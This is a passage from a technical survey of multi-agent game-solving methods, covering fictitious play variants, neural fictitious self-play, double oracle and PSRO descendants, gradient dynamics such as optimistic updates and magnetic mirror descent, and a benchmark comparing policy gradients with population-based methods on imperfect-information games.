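Several recent methods change which mixture the players respond to, or how much weight each response gets. In optimistic fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's latest action twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves that this shrinks the gap at rate 1/t in two-action games whose only equilibrium mixes both actions, so a tenfold improvement takes ten times as many rounds instead of a hundred times as many. The paper's experiments with 15 actions per player suggest the same rate, but it has no proof for games of that size. It also finds that having the players move in turn does not help in matching pennies, a two-action game, where the rate is no better than t^(−1/2) for nearly all starting points.

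*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* has each player predict the opponent's next best response, add it to the record of the opponent's past play, and best-respond to the updated record. This requires computing two best responses per round, but it converges at a rate of 1/t on rock-paper-scissors. Once each method had computed 130 best responses, it did better than ordinary fictitious play in nearly all of 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player.

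The results with neural networks were less clear. Each method had ten runs, and each run trained a population of 11 policies for about five days. In a simple fighting game, the estimated exploitability fell from 10.6 to 7.4, where the maximum is 20. In a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors, it did not change. These estimates measure how much each policy wins against its predecessors, so they would miss any weakness the population did not discover. Eleven rounds are also very few. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play still has a gap of 0.36 at that point.

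Ordinary fictitious play gives the response in round t a weight of 1/t. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose whichever weight makes the duality gap smallest. On rock-paper-scissors, this greedy rule should get stuck at 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses and adding more paper increases the gap. In their experiment, it moved past this point because of rounding errors of a few billionths. They therefore set a small minimum weight, and prove convergence at a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the game. However, choosing the weight requires computing the duality gap for many possible mixtures, which takes most of the computation in a large game.

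None of these results rules out the worst case. The proof for the optimistic method covers only games with two actions, the anticipatory method has the same general bound as the original, and the constant in the greedy method could be very large in a badly behaved game.

### A network that stands in for the average

Storing every past policy becomes impractical when each is a large network. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, train a second network to imitate the average instead. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each player has two networks and two memories:

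- The best-response network learns by reinforcement learning from recent games against the other player. Its memory holds the latest 200,000 steps and discards older ones.
- The average-policy network learns by imitation. Its memory holds up to 2 million examples of what the player did when following its best-response network.

The second memory has to represent the whole history equally. Heinrich and Silver use reservoir sampling, which replaces stored examples at random so that every example ever seen has the same chance of being in memory. When they replaced the reservoir with a window of recent examples, training diverged. This makes sense, because the theorem is about the average over the whole history.

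When policies are averaged in a game with several moves, each policy's weight at a decision should depend on how often it reaches that decision. If one poker policy nearly always folds at once and another usually plays on, their average should behave almost entirely like the second in the last betting round, because the first hardly ever gets there. Recording actions from complete games produces these weights automatically.

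Both players learn at the same time, and each needs the opponent to play its average policy in order to learn a best response to it. But a player who only plays its average policy generates no examples of its own best responses for the second network to learn from. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each player use its best-response network in 10% of games, chosen at random, and its average policy in the rest. Progress stalled when they raised the share to 50%.

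Networks produce only approximate best responses and averages. Heinrich and Silver point to an earlier generalisation of fictitious play that keeps similar guarantees when the errors are suitably controlled, but checking whether a training run meets its conditions is difficult. Their method came close to equilibrium in Leduc poker.

### Diplomacy

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) compares responding to the latest opponent with responding to the average of past ones in a much larger game. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players write orders for all their units and reveal them simultaneously. In the no-press version, they cannot talk to each other. Robinson's guarantee does not apply with seven players, but the methods can still be used.

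Computing an exact best response is infeasible because a single turn allows at least 10^21 combinations of orders. Anthony and colleagues approximate it. For each position, they sample some candidate orders for one player and some likely orders for the other six. A value network estimates how good the position would be after each combination, and the player chooses the candidate with the highest average estimate. They then train a new policy network to imitate these choices, and repeat the process. The first policy network was trained to imitate human players in about 150,000 games.

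Anthony and colleagues tried three versions. The first responds to the latest network. The second trains a single network to imitate the average of all responses so far, much like neural fictitious self-play. The third keeps the old networks and uses one of them, chosen at random, for all six opponents. To compare the versions, they played one agent of each type against six of another, where equal players would score about 14%.

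| One agent trained against | Six trained against the latest network | Six trained against an average in one network | Six trained against saved networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest network | 12.9% | 20.3% | 10.9% |
| An average in one network | 7.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Saved networks | 13.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% |

Training against saved networks worked best, but training against the latest one came close. Training against the latest network also showed no sign of cycling, since nearly every saved version beat all the earlier ones. Inexact responses probably explain part of this. They came from random samples, and half the candidates came from the network that imitated humans, which kept the policies varied. In Colonel Blotto, a game small enough for exact calculation, iterated best response did badly with exact responses and much better with sampled ones. The single-network average may have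 done worst because it kept imitating old, weak responses long after better ones were available.

Anthony and colleagues then attacked the finished agents, using the same sampling method and the agents' own networks. The strongest attackers won 48% of games against six copies of their target. Weaker attackers, which had only a few samples of the target's behaviour, became less successful as the agents trained. But the strongest attack worked about as well at the end of training as it had earlier, even though the agents beat their past versions throughout.

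## Growing a population of policies: double oracle and its descendants

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, however weak it is. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, also keeps past policies, but it works out how often to use each one. It treats the stored policies as the actions of a small game and solves that game. The name refers to two routines, or oracles, that compute a best response for each player. The method has four steps:

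1. Store one starting policy for each player.
2. Record the average payoff of every stored policy against every stored opponent in a table, and find an equilibrium of this small game. Linear programming, a standard technique, does this quickly.
3. For each player, compute a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture, choosing from every policy in the full game.
4. If neither response gains anything, stop and output the two mixtures. Otherwise store the responses and return to step 2.

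Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper, so both store it. Paper beats rock, so both now play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once all three hands are stored, the solution is to throw each a third of the time, and no response gains against that. Double oracle reaches this exact equilibrium in three rounds, while fictitious play only approaches it. Double oracle also solves the game with SafeRock, the action that iterated best response never plays. Against an opponent who throws each hand equally often, SafeRock averages 0.33 per game and the ordinary hands average zero, so double oracle stores SafeRock in the third round.

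Double oracle always stops if the number of pure policies (those that never randomise) is finite. The current mixtures are an equilibrium of the small game, so no stored policy gains against them and any response that gains must be new. Every round except the last therefore adds at least one policy. If the players have m and n pure policies, the method stops within m + n − 1 rounds. When it stops, no policy in the full game gains against either mixture, so the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

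### Games that take exponentially many rounds

This limit can be very large. A pure policy specifies an action for every situation, so a game with k yes-or-no decisions has 2^k pure policies. In practice, double oracle often reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in enormous games. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, construct games in which it does not reach strong play that quickly.

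In a guess-the-string game, player one writes a string of k zeros and ones, and player two wins only by guessing the whole string. Player one has to use all 2^k strings equally often, since player two could exploit any string it favoured. Double oracle cannot reach the exact equilibrium until it has stored every string, but it gets close much sooner. Once both players have stored the same t strings, player one can gain only 2/t by switching to a new one, so a few hundred rounds reduce the possible gain to 0.01, whatever k is.

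The bigger-number game is a more serious problem. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 2^k − 1. The higher number scores 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and the other player loses the same amount. In equilibrium both players pick the top number, but double oracle raises its largest stored number by at most one per round. If that number is M, then M + 1 beats everything the opponent can play and earns the bonus against M. Higher numbers also always win, but they never earn the bonus.

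With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 numbers. If both players start at random, the higher starting number is on average about two-thirds of the way up, which leaves roughly 350,000 rounds. Stopping early does not help, because when both players have stored every number up to M, both play M, and each would lose 2 per game, the largest loss the game allows, to an opponent who plays M + 1. The game itself is small, because the players can enter their numbers one binary digit at a time, which takes only 20 moves.

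Zhang and Sandholm prove five such results. Several assume that the algorithm starts from an unlucky point or always breaks ties in the way that slows it down most.

| Game | Type of game | Policies each player needs in equilibrium | Starting policies | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess-the-string | Zero-sum, nothing hidden | 2^k | Any | Broken in any way |
| Bigger-number | Zero-sum, moves hidden | 1 | Random | None arise |
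| Bigger-number without the bonus | Zero-sum, nothing hidden | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses |
| Incrementing game | Not zero-sum, tree | 1 | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria |
| One of k one-move games, drawn at random | Zero-sum, nothing hidden, tree | 2 | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria and best responses |

In a tree game, only one sequence of moves leads to each position. For zero-sum tree games, the only proof that the algorithm can be slow makes all the pessimistic assumptions at once and relies on one player repeatedly storing responses that gain nothing. A rule that stores a response only if it gains at least some fixed amount would prevent the slowdown in this example, but Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether such a rule is fast in every zero-sum tree game.

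### When reinforcement learning supplies the best response

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game like StarCraft. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy space response oracles (PSRO), which replaces the exact oracle with deep reinforcement learning. Each new policy trains against a frozen mixture of stored opponents, and simulated games fill in its row of the payoff table. The mixture does not have to be an equilibrium of the table. PSRO becomes iterated best response if all the weight is on the latest opponent, and a form of fictitious play if the weights are equal. Methods based on PSRO produced strong programs for StarCraft and the board game Stratego, although PSRO did poorly in a large comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

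The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium assumes an exact oracle, so that failing to find a better response means none exists. When the oracle is learned, that failure may mean only that training failed. If the learned response were always within ε of the best possible payoff, the final mixtures would still form an ε-equilibrium, but deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee this.

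In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) faced this problem in a simulated game where attackers move through a street map towards flags and defenders try to tag them first. All the defenders follow one fixed rule, such as heading for the nearest attacker. The defending side can change their behaviour only by hiding parts of the map from individual defenders before the game starts. With two defenders on a map of 200 locations, there are up to 2^400 ways to do this, so the defence's oracle is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning which locations to hide. The attackers choose from three rules, and their oracle is exact because it can compare all three.

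On a small grid with one attacker and one defender, the rounds went much as in the textbook method. An evasive attacker captured the flag from a defender that could see everything. The network then found a way of hiding locations that stopped this attacker, but a second attacker, which takes the shortest path, still got through. The network's next solution stopped the second attacker but not the first, so both sides mixed their choices and the attackers averaged half a capture per game. Eventually the network found ways of hiding locations that stopped both. Some worked because a defender stands still when it cannot see an attacker, so hiding the attacker at the right moment kept the defender in a good position.

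On larger maps, with two attackers and two defenders, the average number of captures over ten random starting layouts fell by roughly 40% to 55%:

| Map size | Defenders' rule | Captures with full view | Captures after double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 locations | Chase the nearest attacker | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 locations | Patrol near the flags | 1.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 locations | Patrol near the flags | 1.40 | 0.65 |

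In some trials the defence did not improve, sometimes because the starting layout left nothing to improve. In other cases, Frost and colleagues could not tell whether no better way of hiding the map existed or the network had failed to find one.

A result of zero captures removes this doubt, because the defence cannot do better than zero. If the simulated payoffs are accurate, the two sides have reached a true equilibrium, but only of a game with three possible attackers. In a detailed run on the 200-location map, each new attacker rule received more weight than any other as soon as it entered the small game. Frost and colleagues suggest that the defence had specialised against the attackers it had already faced. Zero captures against these three rules is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a fourth.

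The stopping rule can also end a run too early. Frost and colleagues note that double oracle programs commonly stop when the value of the small game barely changes between rounds. Even with exact oracles, that rule would end the rock-paper-scissors run above with both players always throwing paper, because the value is 0 before and after they add paper. Frost and colleagues avoid this particular mistake by continuing whenever they have just added a new attacker rule.

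### Why the mixture can get worse before it gets better

Most PSRO runs in large games end before they converge, so the quality of the intermediate mixtures matters, but it does not always improve. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three policies, A, B and C. B beats A by 1, C beats B by 2, and C draws with A.

If both players have stored only A, each could gain 1 by switching to B, so the duality gap is 2. Double oracle then stores B. Since B beats A, the solution of the small game is to always play B, and each player could now gain 2 by switching to C. The gap has doubled to 4, even though both players have more policies to choose from, because the small game leaves out C and its solution doesn't account for how badly B does against C.

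McAleer and colleagues propose anytime double oracle as a remedy. It solves a separate game for each player, in which that player may use only stored policies but the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution is the least exploitable mixture of the stored policies. In the example, this mixture is two-thirds A and one-third B. B and C each earn 2/3 against it, so the gap is 4/3 instead of 4. The gap can never rise from one round to the next, because storing another policy only adds to the available mixtures.

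Solving a game with an unrestricted opponent is impractical when the game is large, so the reinforcement learning version, Anytime PSRO, trains an opponent against the current mixture while repeatedly adjusting the mixture to do better against it. Exploitability can rise because the opponent is only an approximate best response, but it tended not to in McAleer and colleagues' experiments, which included Leduc poker.

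### Storing better building blocks

PSRO picks one stored policy at the start of each game and follows it to the end, which is wasteful in games with several decisions. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two separate games of rock-paper-scissors. Player one chooses which one to play, both players learn the choice, and they then throw at the same time. Player two needs a plan for each game, which makes nine pure policies. PSRO, run with exact best responses from random starting points, stored all nine in 122 of 150 trials.

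Their extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets a player combine stored policies by taking, in each situation, any action that at least one of them would take there. Three policies are then enough for player two: one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors. Every round before the last must add a new action in some situation, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the number of situations, not exponentially. In Leduc poker, XDO needed about a tenth as many rounds as PSRO.

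A method that needs fewer rounds can still need more computation. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) points out that XDO solves each small game to twice the accuracy of the one before, which takes about four times as many steps. After ten doublings, the small game takes about a million times as many steps as at the start. In the worst case, the total number of steps grows exponentially with the number of situations. The paper proposes periodic double oracle, which computes new best responses at regular intervals, for example every 50 steps, without waiting for an accurate solution. In a sequential version of the Colonel Blotto game, XDO was still much more exploitable than periodic double oracle after visiting more than a million situations.

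The population can also include policies that randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, a single policy that throws each hand a third of the time can replace three pure ones. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds such a policy in every round. While the opponent's best response is training, a new policy trains against it, and the method stores the new policy's average over the whole round alongside the usual best response. The extra policy learns from games that the method plays anyway, so it needs more computation but no more games. The method reduced exploitability faster than PSRO and Anytime PSRO in Leduc poker and a small version of Battleship. The average only roughly approximates an equilibrium policy, and finding an exact one would be as hard as solving the original game.

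### Testing a policy before adding it

Even Anytime PSRO adds whatever response it trains against its current mixture, without checking whether that response improves the population. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that choosing the training mixture using only the payoffs among stored policies can be very inefficient. For every such rule and every number N, there is a game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to store all N first, even with exact best responses. In some of these games the equilibrium is a single policy, and a rule with access to the full game's payoffs would find it in three rounds.

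Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidates and compares the populations that would result from adding each one. It measures a population by the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. Each round has two phases:

- In the exploration phase, the method forms a set of mixtures of the stored policies (16 in Leduc poker). One is the equilibrium of the small game and the others are random. A single network learns a response to each mixture, which is cheaper than training separate networks.
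- In the selection phase, the method estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, using a trained opponent as in Anytime PSRO. It stores the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that the estimate produced.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Kuhn poker (a three-card game), Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards, giving every method the same number of simulated steps. These are the population exploitability estimates for 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs:

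| Method | After 19 million steps | After 38 million | After 154 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with the small game's equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Best other method at the end (NeuPL with AlphaRank) | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.132 |

NeuPL also uses one network for the whole population, and AlphaRank is another rule for weighting stored policies. Combining the two gave lower exploitability than Global PSRO early on, but Global PSRO's final exploitability was about a third of the combination's. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the selection step with a random choice among the candidates, performance dropped sharply, so comparing the candidates accounts for much of the gain. In Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better, because the game is so small that the stored policies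 soon cover most of it.

The Goofspiel figures come from a longer run of the same kind of procedure that Global PSRO uses to select its policies, because exact evaluation would have taken too much computation. If this procedure tends to miss certain weaknesses, it could miss them both when selecting policies and when scoring the result. The lead in Liar's Dice and Leduc poker is better evidence in this respect, since those games are small enough to evaluate exactly.

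### Keeping the history when the population grows

Double oracle solves the small game from scratch whenever a policy is added. Large projects often use a gradual learning rule instead, which increases a policy's weight when it does well against the current opponent. An earlier method, online double oracle, resets the weights to equal values whenever a new policy is added, which discards what it had learned about them.

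*Virtual Double Oracle* (November 2026) gives a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the start. This takes only one evaluation, without replaying earlier rounds, because the new policy's total payoff over those rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average mixture. If two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, the method plays them 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 of the time, whereas a reset would play each of them a third of the time.

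After T rounds with k stored policies, exploitability against the stored policies is at most of order √(k/T), compared with √(k ln k / T) for online double oracle. The proof assumes that the total penalty from inserting policies grows no faster than k. The paper does not prove this assumption, but measurements in matrix games and poker support it.

A discounted version gives the reconstructed history less influence. The paper compares the methods after each player has made 200 best-response checks with exact oracles. The figures are exploitability in the full game, scaled by the largest possible payoff:

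| Game | Weights reset | Full history | Discounted history | Plain double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc with eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Goofspiel with 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice with five-sided dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

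Keeping the history usually works better than resetting it, but plain double oracle has the lowest exploitability in all six games. The new method therefore seems useful mainly when the small game can't be solved exactly. That may be uncommon, since a table of a few hundred policies is easy to solve and most of the computation goes into training the responses. The discounted results also somewhat overstate performance, because they use the discount that turned out best in each game.

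Keeping the full history works less well when the oracle is imperfect. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the best response's actions with random ones, keeping the full history did worse than resetting in Leduc poker (0.031 against 0.022) and Goofspiel (0.300 against 0.208). A heavy discount did better than either, at 0.017 and 0.155. According to the paper, the full history gives too much weight to early, unreliable responses. Responses from reinforcement learning are also imperfect, so a PSRO project would probably need a heavy discount too, but the paper gives no method for choosing its size in advance.

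## Two learners updating at the same time

Fictitious play and double oracle need new best responses in every round. In simultaneous self-play, both sides instead take a small learning step after every batch of games. This takes less compute and yields a single policy to deploy instead of an average or mixture of stored ones. However, the policies can still cycle when updated in small steps, just as they do with best responses.

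### Why the policies spiral outwards

The usual example is the function f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to minimize f and the other chooses y to maximize it. This is the game of matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and the second player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, and y the same for the second player. The second player's average payoff is xy. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, so x and y are 0, and each policy's exploitability is its distance from 0.

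The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players follow their slopes at once with step size η, the updates are:

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring and adding these shows that each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1 this factor is about 1.005, so the distance grows 1.64 times over 100 steps. The point (x, y) spirals outward, circling the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. In the coin game, x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and at either limit a player always shows the same side.

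Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the spiral geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the point would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A step of any finite length follows the tangent, so it ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but the point still moves outwards.

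If the players take turns, the second player responds to the new x instead of the old one. Bailey and colleagues prove that the path then stays bounded if the steps are not too large, because a certain quantity never changes. In this example the quantity is x² + y² − ηxy, which keeps the point on an ellipse if η is below 2. The players still cycle forever without getting closer to equilibrium, but the average of their policies approaches it, as in fictitious play.

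### What the optimistic update repairs

Each player in the spiral reacts to the opponent's current position, which is about to change. The optimistic update assumes that the opponent's next move will repeat its last one, so it replaces y with y plus the latest change in y:

new x = x − η(2y − previous y)

new y = y + η(2x − previous x)

This small correction turns the spiral inwards. Bailey and colleagues compare the corrected step to a chord that cuts across the circle instead of a tangent that leaves it. The extragradient method also turns the spiral inwards. It takes a trial step, computes the slopes there and uses them for the real step, so each update requires computing the slopes twice.

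The table shows the distance from equilibrium for η = 0.1, starting at x = 1 and y = 0 and ignoring the limits at 1 and −1:

| Update | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 | 145 |
| Alternating | between 0.97 and 1.03 | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 |

The optimistic correction depends on the difference between two successive slopes, which here is about a tenth of the size of the slopes. In reinforcement learning, slopes are estimated from sampled games, and the noise in these estimates can easily be larger than that difference. The slopes of a neural network's payoff also change in more complicated ways than those of xy, and training can settle at points that are not equilibria.

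### Why regularisation makes the latest policy converge

Regularisation penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy. In the coin game, suppose the penalty is α/2 times the squared distance between the player's policy and the reference. Each step then also pulls the policy towards the reference. The spiral increases the distance by a fraction of about η²/2 per step, while the pull reduces it by about ηα. If η is less than about 2α, the pull is stronger and the latest policies converge. With η and α both at 0.1, the remaining distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

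The penalty also moves the point the policies converge to. If the reference for both players is to show heads 75% of the time (x = y = 0.5), they settle at about x = −0.045 and y = 0.054, with an exploitability of 0.05. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the exploitability to 0.005, but the step size must shrink too, and convergence takes about a hundred times as many steps. It is faster to keep α at 0.1 and reset the reference to the point where the policies settle. In this game, each reset brings the next settling point about ten times closer to the true equilibrium.

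Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved that both parts of this idea work in general two-player zero-sum games, including those with several moves and hidden information. They studied a standard family of learning rules in which each player favours the actions that have earned the most so far. Without a penalty, if the equilibrium mixes all the actions, the policies keep returning close to where they started. The team then changed the reward. If player one takes action a and player two takes action b, player one receives

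r(a, b) − α log(π₁(a)/μ₁(a)) + α log(π₂(b)/μ₂(b))

where π₁ and π₂ are the current policies and μ₁ and μ₂ are the references. A player pays for taking an action that its policy favours more than the reference does, and the opponent receives the payment, so the game remains zero-sum. The latest policies converge to the equilibrium of this changed game. Using each solution as the next reference produces a sequence that converges to an equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes exact payoffs and continuous learning, so it does not directly cover a neural network that learns from samples. DeepMind later used this approach, under the name regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), to play Stratego.

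### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty into the learning step instead of the reward. They call the reference policy a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each step, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/ρ(a)) when π chooses the actions. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The three terms have different jobs:

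- E[q(a)] is the average payoff of π against the opponent's current policy, where q(a) is the payoff of action a. It pulls the policy towards actions that currently do well.
- α KL(π, ρ) is the penalty for distance from the magnet ρ. The number α, called the temperature, sets its strength.
- (1/η) KL(π, π_t) is the penalty for distance from the current policy π_t. A small step size η makes this penalty large, so the policy changes slowly.

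When the actions are discrete, the answer has a simple formula. The new probability of action a is proportional to

[π_t(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

If every action gives the same reward, this rule moves the policy slightly closer to the magnet. If rewards differ, the exponential factor raises the probability of the actions with higher rewards.

Sokota and colleagues prove that when both players use this update in a one-move game, their latest policies converge exponentially fast, provided α is above zero and η is at most α divided by the square of the largest payoff. The policies' distance from the limit, measured by KL divergence, falls by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per step. The proof also covers games with several moves, but only for a version that updates each player's whole plan together. The version that suits neural networks applies the update separately at each decision.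 It converged in their experiments, but they have not proved that it always does.

The limit is an equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one. With a uniform magnet, which gives every action the same probability, it is a quantal response equilibrium. Each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(q(a)/α), so better actions are more likely but every action keeps some probability. In a one-move game with n actions, a player can gain at most α ln n by switching to a best response. For three actions and α = 0.1, that is about 0.11.

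To approach an equilibrium of the original game, training must either reduce α towards zero or keep moving the magnet. Sokota and colleagues tried both on four small games, including Leduc poker. In one version they gradually reduced the temperature and step size, and in the other they let the magnet trail behind the current policy. The latest policy kept approaching equilibrium in both. The results matched or beat those of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games, though an improved version of CFR, called CFR+, did best. CFR tracks regret, which is how much more each action would have earned than the policy did, and its average policy converges to equilibrium.

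Holeček and Lisý chose R-NaD as the main learning algorithm for NashDreamer partly because it is proven to reach an equilibrium of the original game, while MMD is proven to reach only an equilibrium of the regularised game. They also tested NashDreamer with MMD.

### The link to ordinary policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts a network's weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely. The most widely used one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has close counterparts to all three of MMD's terms. It increases expected reward, limits how far each update can change the policy, and usually includes an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random. With a uniform magnet and n actions, KL(π, ρ) equals ln n minus the entropy of π, so MMD's magnet term is also an entropy bonus. The two methods then differ mainly in how they limit the size of an update.

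PPO may have had a reputation for failing in games with hidden information because its default settings provide too little regularisation. In the neural-network experiments of Sokota and colleagues, MMD became less exploitable with training and PPO did not reliably do so, but they had tuned MMD's temperature and step size and run PPO on its default settings. Rudolph and colleagues found default entropy coefficients between 0 and 0.01 in seven popular software libraries, while values between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average in their own runs. The defaults come from single-agent problems, where a good policy usually doesn't need to stay random, and they provide almost no regularisation in matching pennies.

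### Seven methods on five games

Rudolph and colleagues tested this explanation in a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their hypothesis was that well-tuned policy gradients do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. They used the five games for which they had written exact exploitability code:

| Game | Game states | Situations a player can distinguish | Value to the first player |
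|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 |

In Liar's Dice, players take turns making claims about all the dice, including those they can't see, each higher than the last, until one player challenges the other. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The dark and phantom games hide the opponent's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions and loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

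The team released this code as a package called exp-a-spiel. It represents each policy as a list of probabilities for that player's own sequences of moves, which is about a thousand times smaller than the full game tree. To find a best response, it calculates the value of every sequence against the opponent's policy, then picks the best action at each decision. On a 24-core machine, computing best responses took 11 seconds for Liar's Dice, 27 for the tic-tac-toe games and 47 for the Hex games. The standard library, OpenSpiel, ran out of memory on all five.

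The comparison included seven algorithms:

- three ordinary policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO
- R-NaD, which the paper treats as a non-standard policy gradient
- neural fictitious self-play
- PSRO, the reinforcement learning version of double oracle
- ESCHER, a deep learning version of CFR

In the tuning stage, the team ran every algorithm on every game with 50 combinations of settings and three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs. They created the combinations by multiplying most default values by random powers of two, from 1/8 to 8. In the evaluation stage, they ran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds each, for another 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 results is partly luck. Each run lasted 10 million steps, all algorithms used networks of the same size, and the whole project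 took more than 345,000 processor hours.

The ordinary policy gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the four specialised methods outperformed them. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD came close to them or matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did poorly in most games, although some of its runs found an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex. Unusually, the first player in that game has a winning strategy that never randomises, so a single stored policy can be enough.

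Direct matches gave a similar ranking. These are MMD's average winnings per game, with each side moving first half the time:

| Game | Against PPO | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
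| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The team also tested whether PSRO's best responses had too little training by allowing up to 160,000 games per response instead of 8,000. The results got worse. On Abrupt Dark Hex, the best tenth of settings had an exploitability (maximum 1) of 0.75 or lower in the original range and 0.93 or lower in the new one. With a fixed total of 10 million steps, training each response for longer leaves time for fewer rounds.

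Fictitious play can also remain exploitable for reasons that better neural networks would not fix. Even with exact calculations and no networks, its exploitability on Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe was still 0.29 after 512 rounds, compared with 0.016 for CFR and 0.0005 for CFR+.

### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, and they expect the ranking to differ in other games, since it already varied among these. They tested only one algorithm from each of the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families. For the first two they used the original algorithm, although dozens of later variants exist, especially of PSRO. Other settings might have helped the losing methods. Longer training might have too, since preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at 10 million steps.

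The starting points for tuning also favoured the policy gradients somewhat. Their default entropy coefficient was 0.05, taken from the earlier MMD work on this kind of game, while neural fictitious self-play started from settings for Leduc poker, a far smaller game. The tuning range was wide enough to reduce this advantage but may not have removed it. The results are good evidence that any comparison should include a tuned policy gradient, but weaker evidence that methods based on populations of policies are worse in general.

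Doing best in this comparison also doesn't make a policy safe. When the team checked its version of MMD against the original results, it used trained attackers to measure exploitability and found about 0.14 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 on Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. Those are lower bounds, and exact solvers reached an exploitability below 0.002 on both games.

### Follow-up work in 2026

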